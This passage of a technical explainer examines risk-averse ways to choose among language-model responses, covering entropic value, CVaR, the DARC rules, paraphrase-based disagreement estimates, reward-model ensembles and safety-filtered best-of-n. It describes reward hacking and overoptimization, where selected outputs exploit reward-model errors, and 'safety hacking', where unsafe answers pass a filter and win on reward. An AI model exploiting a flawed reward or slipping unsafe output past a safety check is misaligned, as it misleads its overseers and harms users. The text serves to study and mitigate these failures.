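A's ratings have a variance of 6.75, so the approximation gives 7.16 for β = 0.1, where the exact value is 7.13. For β = 0.5 it gives 5.81 instead of 5.49. The approximation is too high for A because variance doesn't distinguish unusually low ratings from unusually high ones. Ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have the same average and variance as ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 10, but with β = 0.5 the first set's risk premium is 2.01, about twice the second set's 0.96, because its outlier is a low rating.

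### The same value as a worst case

The people who use a system may not resemble the people who rated its answers. Suppose an opponent can change the mix of raters to make a response look bad, but incurs a penalty for moving far from the original mix. The lowest value the opponent can reach for the response's score plus the penalty is exactly V.

The proof follows the one for the tilted distribution in the second section, except that low ratings gain weight instead of high rewards. Let p_i be rater i's original share. The opponent's best mix, q\*, multiplies each share by e^(−β·rating) and rescales the results to sum to one. Taking logarithms shows that rater i's rating equals V − (1/β) · log(q\*_i / p_i). Averaging this over any mix q and adding the penalty gives

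average rating under q + KL(q ‖ p)/β = V + KL(q ‖ q\*)/β

The last term is never negative, so the total is never below V, and it equals V when q is q\*.

The result is classical. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the underlying formula to Donsker and Varadhan, and the textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) uses it to connect worst-case planning with risk aversion.

For A with β = 0.5, people like the rater who gave a 3 make up 87% of the opponent's best mix. The mix has an average rating of 3.78, and adding the penalty of 1.71 gives 5.49.

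The equation also implies that any other mix of the same raters would give an average rating of at least V − KL(q ‖ p)/β. If half of A's users were like the unhappy rater, the divergence would be 0.14 nats and this lower bound would be 5.21, while the actual average would be 6.

This guarantee is weaker than one covering every population within a fixed distance. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) points out that the entropic formula corresponds to a penalty of fixed strength on distance, not a fixed limit on it. With a fixed limit, the β that gives the worst case would differ from one response to the next. Changing the mix of raters also cannot add anyone new, so if no low-income student rated the chatbot's answers, V does not reflect what the Pell Grant information is worth to them.

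### Other measures of a divided response

Several simpler measures also favour B over A. The table adds two weaker responses, C and D, to show how the measures differ.

| Measure | A: 9, 9, 9, 3 | B: 7, 7, 7, 7 | C: 4, 4, 4, 10 | D: 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Entropic value, β = 0.5 | 5.49 | 7 | 4.54 | 4 |
| Lowest rating | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| CVaR, worst half | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
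| Average minus one standard deviation | 4.9 | 7 | 2.9 | 4 |

Ranking responses by their lowest rating lets one careless or hostile rater veto any of them. The rule also gets harsher as more people rate, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who hates the response.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. With enough ratings, it is less sensitive to one person than the lowest rating is. With five raters, the worst 10% is half a person, so Zou and colleagues round up to one person, and CVaR becomes the lowest rating. CVaR also ignores every rating above its cut-off, which is why C and D tie in the table. The entropic value V uses every rating. The floor above implies that the CVaR of the worst share α is at least V − log(1/α)/β, so raising V raises this lower bound.

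CVaR can also be applied to cases other than raters. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies it to the toxicity of a model's responses. It used one toxicity classifier as a stand-in for human judgement and a retrained version of that classifier as the automatic score. The stand-in gave extreme scores more often, so an automatic score can make the worst cases look milder than they are. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single model whose CVaR level the operator can change at inference time. The paper gives no rule for choosing the level, so CVaR leaves that choice open, as β does.

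Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a similar idea, scoring each answer by a low quantile of its predicted scores. They trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each answer, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Answers on which the two goals conflict then get a wide distribution. They tested the models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Using the 1st percentile of each answer's distribution cut this to 13.4% with the better of two versions. Accuracy at judging helpfulness on harmless prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

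### Two routes to the standard deviation

The rule in the last row of the table belongs to a popular family that selects answers by their average score minus k standard deviations. Two different arguments lead to this kind of rule.

The first argument concerns uncertainty about the average. With n candidates and m ratings of each, Zou and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true average is at least

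sample average − c · SD · √(log(n/δ)/m) − c · (width of the scale) · log(n/δ)/m

where c is a constant and SD is the standard deviation of the candidate's ratings. The last term is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the choice. Picking the highest lower bound is then the same as picking the highest average minus k · SD, with k = c · √(log(n/δ)/m).

The bound justifies the form of the rule but not any particular numbers. With 16 candidates, five raters, a ten-point scale and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 38 points using the constants in the proof. Getting it below one point would take about 150 raters per candidate. Zou and colleagues call the bound conservative and recommend tuning k.

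The second argument concerns disagreement, and it again uses an opponent who changes the mix of raters. Let w_i be the factor by which the opponent changes rater i's share, and suppose the average of (w − 1)² may be at most ρ. (This average is twice the χ² divergence as defined in the previous section.) The change in the average rating is the average of (w − 1) · (rating − mean). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the fall is never more than √ρ · SD, so

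worst-case average ≥ average − √ρ · SD

The two arguments give the same formula but different results as ratings accumulate. In the lower confidence bound, k shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so with enough raters the penalty for disagreement becomes negligible and the rule selects A. If ρ stays fixed, the penalty remains however many people rate, as does the penalty in the entropic value.

The formula has a flaw that the entropic value avoids. Every rater likes C at least as much as D, yet C scores 2.9 in the table and D scores 4. No mix of people who give 4s and 10s can have an average below 4, so 2.9 is not a real worst case. The formula is exact only when none of the opponent's best weights is negative, and for C with ρ = 1, the weight on people who gave a 10 would have to be negative. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes the related point that a direct penalty on variance is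 not coherent, meaning that it breaks standard conditions for a sensible measure of risk. The paper optimises a true worst case instead.

### The rules of DARC

Zou and colleagues build four rules on the entropic value. The table applies them to A and B with β = 0.1. At this β, A has a V of 7.13 and a premium of 0.37.

| Rule | What it returns | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic value | The response with the highest V | A |
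| Risk budget | The highest V among responses with a premium of at most τ | B, if τ = 0.25 |
| Risk penalty | The highest V − w · premium | B, if w is above 0.35 |
| Near-tie rule | The smallest standard deviation among responses with a V within ε of the best | B, if ε is at least 0.14 |

The risk penalty extends the entropic value rule, because V − w · premium equals the average minus (1 + w) times the premium. The near-tie rule gives up at most ε of entropic value to get a less disputed response.

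Zou and colleagues describe the budget and the penalty as equivalent ways to tune the balance, but with a short list of candidates they can select different answers. Suppose three candidates have V values of 6, 6.4 and 8 and premiums of 0, 0.3 and 1. A budget of 0.5 selects the middle one, but no value of w does. The third candidate wins when w is below 2, and the first wins when w is above 2.

A developer who has several reward models can also guard against one of them being wrong. DARC calculates an entropic value V_j from each model's scores and combines them with the same formula:

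combined V = −(1/γ) · log( average over the models of e^(−γ·V_j) )

This soft worst case is close to the plain average of the models' values when γ is small and to the lowest value when γ is large. If three models give one candidate 1.2, 1.0 and −0.5, and all give another 0.5, the first has the higher plain average, 0.57 to 0.50. With γ = 1, the second scores higher, 0.50 to 0.26. For the risk budget, DARC uses the highest premium that any of the models implies, so one model can rule a candidate out.

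Reward models use different scales, so DARC first rescales each model's scores for every prompt to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates. A budget then limits disagreement relative to how much the scores vary on that prompt. The rescaling also magnifies trivial differences on prompts where the candidates are about equally good.

Two reward models may disagree about something that every user would judge alike, because one of them is wrong. In that case, the soft worst case guards against the errors described in the previous section, and a developer could reduce the need for it by training better reward models.

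### What a risk budget promises

The budget limits only disagreement among raters, so a response that everyone rates 2 has a premium of zero and passes any budget. With β = 0.1 and τ = 0.25, a response can pass if 14% of raters give it a 3 and the rest give it a 9. It can also pass if 81% give it a 3 and the rest give it a 9, because most raters then agree that it is poor. Selecting for a high V keeps such responses out only if a better candidate also passes. Limiting harm requires a separate harm score, which a cost model can supply.

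Horton and colleagues explain why inequality measures that ignore the overall level go wrong in this way. Such a measure would rank a town where everyone earns $1 above one where half earn $5 and half earn $10. With β = 0.5, the entropic value is 1 for the first town and 6.23 for the second, but ranking by the premium alone would put the first town ahead.

A minimum entropic value V gives a more useful guarantee, that the share of raters who give a response a mark of t or lower is at most e^(−β·(V − t)). If V is 7 and β is 0.5, at most 14% of raters gave the response a 3 or lower. With β = 0.1 the limit is 67%, so a small β guarantees little about the unhappiest raters.

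DARC also ignores the budget when no candidate meets it, and returns the response with the highest V from the whole list. If 5% of the reference model's responses to a prompt meet the budget, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 candidates will. This probably happens most often on the most divisive prompts, where a developer would most want the limit to hold. A system that needs a firm limit would have to draw more candidates, decline to answer or pass the query to a person.

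In their experiments, Zou and colleagues avoided empty lists by setting τ at the 25th percentile of the premiums among each prompt's own candidates, so that about a quarter always passed. They then returned the passing response with the highest average. This limit rises and falls with how divisive the candidates are, so it does not cap disagreement at any fixed level.

Even a fixed budget limits only the disagreement that shows up in the sampled ratings. Suppose that 90% of users would rate a response 9 and 10% would rate it 1. Its true premium at β = 0.1 is 0.36, which is over a budget of 0.25. But a random sample of five raters will include none of the unhappy users 59% of the time, and the measured premium is then zero. Choosing among many candidates makes this worse, because a response whose critics were missing from the sample gets both a high average rating and a low premium, which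 makes it more likely to be chosen.

### Who gains and who loses

Zou and colleagues describe a prompt that asks whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. Best-of-n chose a response arguing that the agency erodes constitutional freedoms, and five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC's near-tie rule chose a calmer account of the agency's legal standing, which got 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The rater who had given the first response a 9 scored the second two points lower, and the rater who had given the first a 1 scored the second seven points higher.

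The average also rose, from 5.0 to 7.2, so selecting on these raters' average would have led to the same choice. The example shows a mismatch between the reward model's scores and what people wanted, not a trade-off between a higher average and more agreement.

When there is a trade-off between users, the entropic value gives more weight to those who would be worst served. Suppose 80% of the college chatbot's users have high incomes. They rate an answer with the Pell Grant information 6 and one without it 7, while the low-income users rate the two answers 10 and 3. Four-fifths of comparisons favour leaving the information out, but with β = 0.5, the entropic value is 6.38 for the answer that includes it and 5.35 for the one that does not.

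A risk budget can work against the same students. Suppose three of the four raters have no use for the information in response C and rate it 4, while the fourth, a low-income student, rates it 10. With β = 0.1, C's premium is 0.30, so a budget of 0.25 excludes it and the system returns D, which everyone rates 4. The student's rating falls by six points and no one else's rises. Maximising V alone would have kept C. In this example, the risk penalty also selects D only when w is above about 4, and the near-tie rule only when ε is at least 1.2. A developer who is mainly worried about people the system serves badly should therefore start with the entropic value and add a budget only if disagreement is itself a problem.

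Neither the average nor the entropic value gives very small groups much protection. If 99% of raters give a response a 9 and 1% give it a 1, the average is 8.92 and the entropic value with β = 0.1 is 8.88. Raising β to 0.5 lowers the entropic value to 8.14, but it also gives each unhappy rater more influence over the score. If the rater who gave A a 3 had given it a 1 instead, A's average would have fallen by 0.5 and its entropic value by 1.83. Raters who know this have a reason to exaggerate their dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can also gain by misreporting under ordinary preference learning, so the problem is not unique to risk-averse rules.

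Whether to avoid a disputed answer also depends on why raters disagree. If some raters spotted an error that others missed, the system should mark the response down. If the prompt is unclear, the best reply may be a clarifying question. If raters differ in how much detail they want, the least disputed answer may be one that nobody likes very much. A system that knows each user's tastes could avoid this compromise by giving long answers to some people and short ones to others.

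## Estimating disagreement, and how the risk rules performed

The risk rules in the previous section need several ratings of every candidate. With 16 candidates and five raters, each query needs 80 human ratings, which no chat service can collect before it replies. The service has to estimate disagreement from something a computer can measure, and that estimate may not match how much human raters would disagree.

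### Rescoring paraphrases

Zou and colleagues have a language model rewrite each candidate several times. They instruct it to change only wording, phrasing or formatting, to keep every fact, number and name, and to stay within 10% of the original length. Automatic checks discard rewrites that change the length too much or alter a number, date or name. A reward model then scores the original and its paraphrases, about eight versions in all, and the system treats each score as if it were a different person's rating. It computes the average, the standard deviation and the entropic value from these scores.

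This directly measures the reward model's sensitivity to wording, which can be extreme. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, a collection of varied questions for chatbots, the scores of best-of-n responses had an average standard deviation of 6.5 across paraphrases. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 6.5-point lead implies that 99.8% of people would prefer the higher-scoring version, even though both versions should mean the same thing.

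Zou and colleagues tested whether the measure tracks human disagreement by comparing it with the spread of five people's ratings of the best-of-n response to each of 500 prompts. The rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for the response's mean score and length. Of the 100 prompts on which people disagreed most, 64 were also among the 100 that scored highest on the measure, compared with 20 expected by chance.

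This is good evidence that the measure can flag disputed prompts. It is weaker evidence that it works for choosing between responses, because the check used one response per prompt, while the risk rules compare many responses to the same prompt. A measure could detect that political questions divide people more than arithmetic does and still be useless for finding the least divisive of 16 political answers.

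The measure also overestimates disagreement in some cases and underestimates it in others. One prompt asked what position you are in after overtaking the second person in a race. The raters all gave the correct answer the same mark, but the reward model's scores for its paraphrases had a standard deviation of 3.2. Another response, to a probability question, broke off before the final number. The raters' marks had a standard deviation of 1.6, but the paraphrase scores hardly varied because the paraphrases were incomplete too. Zou and colleagues recommend separate checks for errors and incomplete answers.

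Paraphrases can also preserve features that a reward model overrates, such as flattery or padding. Zou and colleagues therefore tried rewrites that remove these features. On prompts that test for such flaws, using an even mix of paraphrases and these rewrites raised the rank correlation with human disagreement from 0.46 to 0.57. Over all prompts, the correlation rose only from 0.65 to 0.67.

Scoring eight versions of each candidate reportedly adds only 2% to the response time, raising it from 9.49 to 9.68 seconds. That increase cannot include the time to write the paraphrases, because 16 candidates need more than 100 of them and generation time did not increase.

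### Why the guarantees do not carry over

The lower confidence bound in the previous section assumes independent ratings drawn from the users whose average it bounds. When one reward model scores different paraphrases, the scores share that model's errors. Scoring eight hundred paraphrases would give a very precise estimate of the model's average score but add no information about users.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a conditional result instead. Suppose that, for every candidate, the average paraphrase score is within e₁ of the average human rating in a sample, and the two standard deviations are within e₂ of each other. If the rule subtracts k standard deviations, the lower bound of the response it picks is then at most

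2 · (e₁ + k · e₂)

below the best available. This is useful only if both errors are small. By the paper's own figures, the two standard deviations differed by 0.62 on average, while the average human standard deviation was only 0.67. A measure that always returned zero would have had an average error of about 0.67. A rank correlation of 0.65 is compatible with errors this large because it depends only on order. The measure can therefore help to sort prompts, but a risk budget of 0.25 on paraphrase scores does not cap disagreement among people at 0.25.

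### Using several reward models

Another approach is to score each response with an ensemble of several reward models and treat differences between their scores as a warning. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs fewer resources, runs one reward model several times, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They used a much larger reward model as the true reward and drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. They compared three ways to combine the five models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus half the variance. The third is the small-β approximation to the entropic value with β = 1.

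With clean training labels, all three rules raised the final true reward by about 30% over a typical single model. With a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement, the improvement was up to about 75%. Selecting on the average still led to reward hacking in the noisy case, because one model's inflated score can pull up the average. True reward did not decline under the two cautious rules.

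Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with reward models trained on human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but when two from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

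On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the unselected model 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. Averaging five reward models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Penalising disagreement, by subtracting the standard deviation or taking the lowest score, usually did no better than the plain average at these moderate values of n, so most of the benefit came from averaging out errors. These results may differ from those of Coste and colleagues because the latter used much smaller reward models, noisier labels and far larger n.

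Taking the lowest score also requires the reward models' scores to be comparable. Each model can add its own constant to every score for a prompt without changing its predictions, so a model with a low enough constant would always supply the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues train their models to keep scores centred near zero, while DARC rescales the scores for each prompt.

No way of combining scores can remove an error that all the models share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and half of that variance is common to all of them. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can lower it below 0.5. The spread between the models does not measure the shared half. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this when they trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models. About 8% of the human-preferred answers in their data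 were formatted as lists, but lists rose to roughly half of the chatbot's answers because most of the reward models overrated them. They suggest that dropout may fail in the same way on responses unlike the training data.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by using a single reward model with three output layers, each giving its own score. In reinforcement learning, it did about as well as three separate models, but the three outputs share nearly all of the network, so they are likely to share many errors too. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that training on the average of k independently drawn reward models approaches the result of training on their long-run average, with an error that shrinks like 1/√k. Enough models will therefore remove reward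 hacking if that long-run average is the true reward, but the trained model will inherit any bias in it.

### Choosing the response closest to the others

A system can also do without a reward model and compare the candidates with one another. Minimum-Bayes-risk selection, which translation researchers have used since the early 2000s, returns the response y with the highest

average of u(y, y′) over all n candidates y′

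where u measures how similar two texts are. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is a majority vote. For longer texts, u can be a softer measure such as BLEU, so that two translations of a sentence support each other even if they differ by a word. The "risk" in the name is the expected loss from returning a response that differs from what the model would usually produce. It has nothing to do with raters.

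The method assumes that the model's typical answer is a good one. *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) weakens this assumption by drawing the candidates from several models, obtained either from separate training runs or from one run that learns a range of plausible values for each weight. Many settings of a model's weights fit its training data about equally well, and an answer that most of them support is less likely to be a quirk of one.

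They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to translate from English to German. With the same number of comparisons, candidates from one model gave a BLEU score of 19.7, compared with 20.9 for four models sampled from a single run and 21.2 for models from four separate runs. For much smaller networks trained from scratch, sampling several models from one run gave no consistent advantage over one model with equal computation. Gains were larger when the models produced more varied outputs, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding about pretraining runs.

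Average similarity can also indicate when to decline to answer. In a German-to-English translation test, Daheim and colleagues found that translation quality rose when the system answered only the queries on which its candidates agreed most. This worked with a single model as long as the candidates were sampled randomly, and it worked better with several models.

However, how much the candidates agree can differ from how much people agree about them. A model may give nearly the same answer to a political question every time, though half its readers may dislike it. It may also write ten poems for the same prompt that have little in common but all please the reader.

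### The human evaluation

Zou and colleagues tested their rules by having five people score each selected response from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had chosen it. About a tenth of the items were checks for careless rating. They planned to use separate groups of raters for choosing responses and for grading them. But the near-tie rule's main results also appear in a comparison of different kinds of paraphrase, so for those results they evidently used paraphrase scores to choose the responses.

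The table shows results for responses from the original language model. The last column is the average rating over the worst-rated 10% of prompts.

| Selection rule | Mean rating | Disagreement (standard deviation) | CVaR, worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| Regularised best-of-n | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 |
| Caution | 7.82 | 0.61 | 7.15 |
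| Dropout penalty | 7.73 | 0.64 | 7.19 |
| Entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| Risk budget | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| Near-tie rule | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

The near-tie rule did best in every column. The CVaR here averages over prompts, so a higher value means fewer prompts with poor answers, not better treatment of the unhappiest rater on each prompt. Zou and colleagues replaced caution's prediction error with a classifier that detects mismatched or damaged answers, and regularised best-of-n's similarity score with the response's average log-probability per token, so the comparison does not fairly test either method as originally designed.

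### Why a risk-averse rule raised the average

The near-tie rule is designed to give up some average human rating for more agreement, but it raised the average by half a point, probably by avoiding the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-n could be beaten on this measure only because it selected on the reward model's scores rather than on the average human ratings themselves. A response whose score changes sharply when someone rewords it is more likely to have a high score because of an error.

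The results for the other rules support this explanation. All of them beat best-of-n on mean rating, including rules that don't measure disagreement. Best-of-Poisson, which here ignored a random share of the 16 candidates, gained 0.23 points. Ignoring candidates at random can help only if the highest-scoring response tends to be worse than those ranked below it. A row for a randomly chosen candidate would have shown how much of each gain came just from avoiding the highest-scoring response.

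One prompt asked for the lyrics to the third verse of a Rick Astley song. Best-of-n returned a rambling account of the song's structure followed by lyric-like text, which the five raters scored 3, 5, 6, 3 and 6. The near-tie rule returned a short answer saying that the song has no third verse and that the model could not reproduce lyrics, which they scored 8, 8, 7, 8 and 7. Every rater scored the second response higher, so no rater was worse off under the near-tie rule.

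The gains were largest where people disagreed most about the best-of-n response. When Zou and colleagues sorted the prompts into fifths by that disagreement, the near-tie rule's gain in mean rating rose from 0.13 in the least disputed fifth to 1.04 in the most disputed, with gains of 0.24, 0.45 and 0.76 in between. In the least disputed fifth, 80 of 100 comparisons were ties.

Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a response usually gets an 8 from everyone, but one of the five raters happens to give it a 3. Its average falls to 7 and its standard deviation rises from 0 to 2.2, which moves the prompt into a more disputed group. Another response of equal quality, without the unlucky rating, then looks one point better. Sorting the prompts by one set of ratings and measuring the gains with another would remove this effect.

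### Figures that do not agree

Zou and colleagues summarise each method with a trade-off score, the mean minus about twice the standard deviation. In the human evaluation, the near-tie rule raised this score from 6.22 to 6.98. The higher mean contributed 0.52 of the 0.76 gain, and the lower disagreement contributed 0.24.

On the most disputed fifth of prompts, two of the printed trade-off scores are 0.30 too high. The entropic value rule has a mean of 8.18 and a standard deviation of 0.74, which gives 6.70, but the table lists 7.00. The near-tie rule's figures give 7.04, but the table lists 7.34. With the corrected values, both rules still beat best-of-n (5.62) and the best of the other selection rules (6.33), but the entropic value rule falls behind the risk budget (6.81).

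There is a larger discrepancy in the main result. The main table reports an average gain of 0.52 for the near-tie rule over best-of-n, but an appendix analysis of absolute human ratings on 500 prompts puts the gain at 0.13. For the fifth of prompts where people disagreed most about the best-of-n response, the gain is 0.35 in the appendix and 1.04 in the main table. Zou and colleagues do not reconcile the figures. When they converted the appendix ratings into comparisons, the near-tie rule won 60% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Both analyses favour the rule, but its effect on average quality could be only a quarter as large as the main table reports.

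The source of the prompts is also unclear. Zou and colleagues say they ran the human evaluation on MT-Bench, whose published version has 80 questions, but they report results for 500 prompts. They do not explain, in the main text or the appendix, where the others came from. If many of the 500 are variants of the same questions, they provide less independent evidence than 500 separate prompts would, and the reported error bars are too narrow.

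### Automated tests and retrained models

The automated tests used a reward model in place of people. The table compares best-of-n with the near-tie rule. Risk is the standard deviation of the scores across paraphrases.

| Language model and prompts | Mean reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 4.53 → 4.46 | 6.50 → 5.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 4.52 → 4.38 | 7.46 → 5.60 |
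| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench | 4.09 → 3.96 | 3.54 → 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 3.29 → 3.18 | 3.11 → 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 6.31 → 6.18 | 3.14 → 2.53 |

Risk fell by 16% to 25% while mean reward fell by no more than 0.14. But the near-tie rule picks the response with the smallest spread of paraphrase scores among those with nearly the best entropic value, so a fall in that spread is almost automatic. The trade-off score counts the spread double, so it favours a rule that selects for a small spread. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the score as supporting evidence. The tests do show that the candidate lists usually contained a response with steadier scores and almost the same reward.

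In a test with three reward models, the near-tie rule beat best-of-n on 296 of 500 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. This test has a similar weakness, because the same three models guided the selection and judged the results.

The human evaluation also covered two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which Zou and colleagues fine-tuned with DPO variants that allow for some wrong preference labels. With conservative DPO, switching from best-of-n to the near-tie rule raised the mean rating from 7.80 to 8.03 and cut disagreement from 0.65 to 0.54. With robust DPO, the switch barely changed the mean, from 8.17 to 8.15, but it cut disagreement from 0.69 to 0.58 and raised the average over the worst tenth of prompts from 7.20 to 7.60. Of all the results, the one for robust DPO is closest to the trade-off the theory describes, in which disagreement falls and the average drops very slightly.

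## Adding a safety constraint to the selection

A harmful answer can please every rater, so neither a high average rating nor a cap on disagreement will reliably exclude it. Many systems therefore also score each candidate for harm. This score may come from a cost model trained on judgements of how harmful responses are, or from a safety classifier that estimates the probability that a response is unsafe. The selection rule then has to combine the harm score with the reward.

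### A hard limit or a weighted penalty

Constrained best-of-n uses a hard limit. It draws n responses, discards those whose harm score is over the limit, and returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. A weighted penalty keeps every candidate and returns the one with the highest value of

reward − w · cost

Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. The responses and scores below are invented.

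| Response | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mix two strong cleaning products for a faster result. | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Use one drain cleaner, wear gloves and never combine it with anything else. | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Pour in hot water, then use a plunger. | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Sorry, I can't help with that. | −1.0 | 0.0 |

A hard limit of 0.5 returns the advice about one drain cleaner. The penalty returns the dangerous advice if w is below 1, the drain cleaner if w is between 1 and 3, the plunger if w is between 3 and 22, and the refusal if w is above 22. Under the penalty, a high enough reward can also outweigh the harm. If the reward model had given the dangerous advice 4.0, a penalty with w = 2 would have chosen it, while the hard limit would still have rejected it. The hard limit's weakness is that it accepts a cost of 0.49 and rejects a cost of 0.51, even though the two are nearly equal.

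A rectified penalty charges only for the part of the cost that is over the limit:

reward − w · max(0, cost − limit)

In the example, any w above 1.5 selects the drain cleaner, and raising w further never changes the choice to the plunger or the refusal. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fine-tune a model with this kind of penalty, applied to the average cost of its responses. If average rewards can differ by at most R, the best model under the penalty exceeds the limit by at most R/w, because the penalty for any larger excess would outweigh the most reward it could gain. As they point out, this enforces safety on average, not for each response. If a reranker applied the same penalty to each candidate, a large w would make it behave almost like a hard limit.

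All of these rules depend on the cost model. Pandit and colleagues criticise the one in Safe RLHF, a 2023 training method that scores helpfulness and harm separately. That cost model learns partly from comparisons of which response is more harmful, even when both are harmless. Five harmless responses give ten comparisons but only five "safe" labels, so the comparisons can push a harmless response's score into the unsafe range. The model also reacts to keywords. When a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, it gave an unsafe score to a reply that recommended calling a locksmith.

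Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on plain safe and unsafe labels, and it agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. Human evaluators preferred their fine-tuned model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. These preferences reflect the whole training method, so they don't measure how well the classifier would work as a filter for reranking.

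### How the filter fails as n grows

Suppose that 2% of the reference model's draws are unsafe but pass the filter. A set of 32 draws then contains at least one such response 48% of the time, since 1 − 0.98³² = 0.48. The user will see an unsafe response if the reward model scores it above every safe candidate.

In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) use the term "safety hacking" for cases where the selected response passes the learned safety check but violates the true safety standard. They separate two causes. Contamination is the share of unsafe responses among those the filter accepts. Amplification is the further increase in the chance of selecting an unsafe response that comes from choosing the accepted response with the highest reward.

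Their main theorem compares the highest rewards of safe and unsafe responses. Pick any reward level s. Let A be the chance that one draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above s, and let B be the same chance for an unsafe draw. If the n draws include an accepted unsafe response above s but no accepted safe one, constrained best-of-n must return an unsafe response. It therefore does so with probability at least

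(1 − A)ⁿ − (1 − A − B)ⁿ

Suppose that, in the example, a quarter of the passing unsafe responses score above s, which makes B 0.5%, and that A is 0.1%. The user then gets an unsafe response at least 14% of the time with 32 draws and at least 56% of the time with 256. A similar formula gives an upper bound.

Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as n grows if unsafe responses dominate the highest rewards. The precise condition is that, at some reward level s, which may rise with n, n·A shrinks to zero while n·B grows without limit. If reward errors have normal tails and true rewards stay within a fixed range, this condition holds whenever the errors are more spread out among unsafe responses than among safe ones. Yano and colleagues describe the same competition for the highest rewards between correct and wrong answers when there is no filter.

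Even when the filter's average error is low, best-of-n can often return unsafe answers if n is large. In one of the paper's examples, a model gives an unsafe answer with a small probability ε, the filter only just accepts it, and the reward model scores it slightly too high. If ε is one in 1,000, the filter judges 99.9% of draws correctly, but best-of-3,000 returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time. Best-of-32 returns it only 3% of the time, so a small error rate may be tolerable if n is also small.

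In a simulation, the filter accepted 40% of draws, of which 39 percentage points were safe and 1 was unsafe. The standard deviation of the reward errors was five times as large for unsafe responses as for safe ones. The unsafe share of answers selected from the accepted draws rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When the errors were equally large in both groups, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 draws.

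The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and ranked those that passed with the Beaver reward model. They then measured actual safety with a separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite. Of the answers the system gave, 9.1% were unsafe with one draw per prompt and 13.4% with 256.

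At 256 draws, only 1.6 points of that 13.4% came from prompts where every accepted response was unsafe. In nearly all the other cases, a safe response was available, but an unsafe one had a higher reward. Replacing Beaver with the Skywork reward model, with the same candidates and filter, lowered the unsafe share at 256 draws to 6.8%, less than with a single draw. A possible reason is that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which trains its reward model on helpfulness and leaves harm to the cost model, so Beaver may well reward full compliance with a harmful request.

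Most of the 13.4% was therefore contamination that would have existed without any selection. Whether more draws helped or hurt depended on the reward model, so a developer should test the filter and the reward model together, at the n the system will use.

### Selecting less aggressively among the accepted responses

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues propose, constrained pessimistic sampling, cuts off extreme rewards at fixed levels and then applies the χ² rule of InferenceTimePessimism to the accepted responses. If a share κ of accepted responses is unsafe, R is the range of the rewards after the cut-off, and η is the strength of the χ² penalty, the rule returns an unsafe response with probability at most

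κ + √( R · κ · (1 − κ) / η )

whenever it returns anything. Like the original rule's guarantee, this bound does not depend on n, but it is loose. In the simulation, κ was 2.5%, R was 4 and η was 1, which gives a bound of 34%, while the measured rate never went above 2.4%. With η at 0.02, the rule behaved more like best-of-n, and the rate reached 15% at 8,192 draws.

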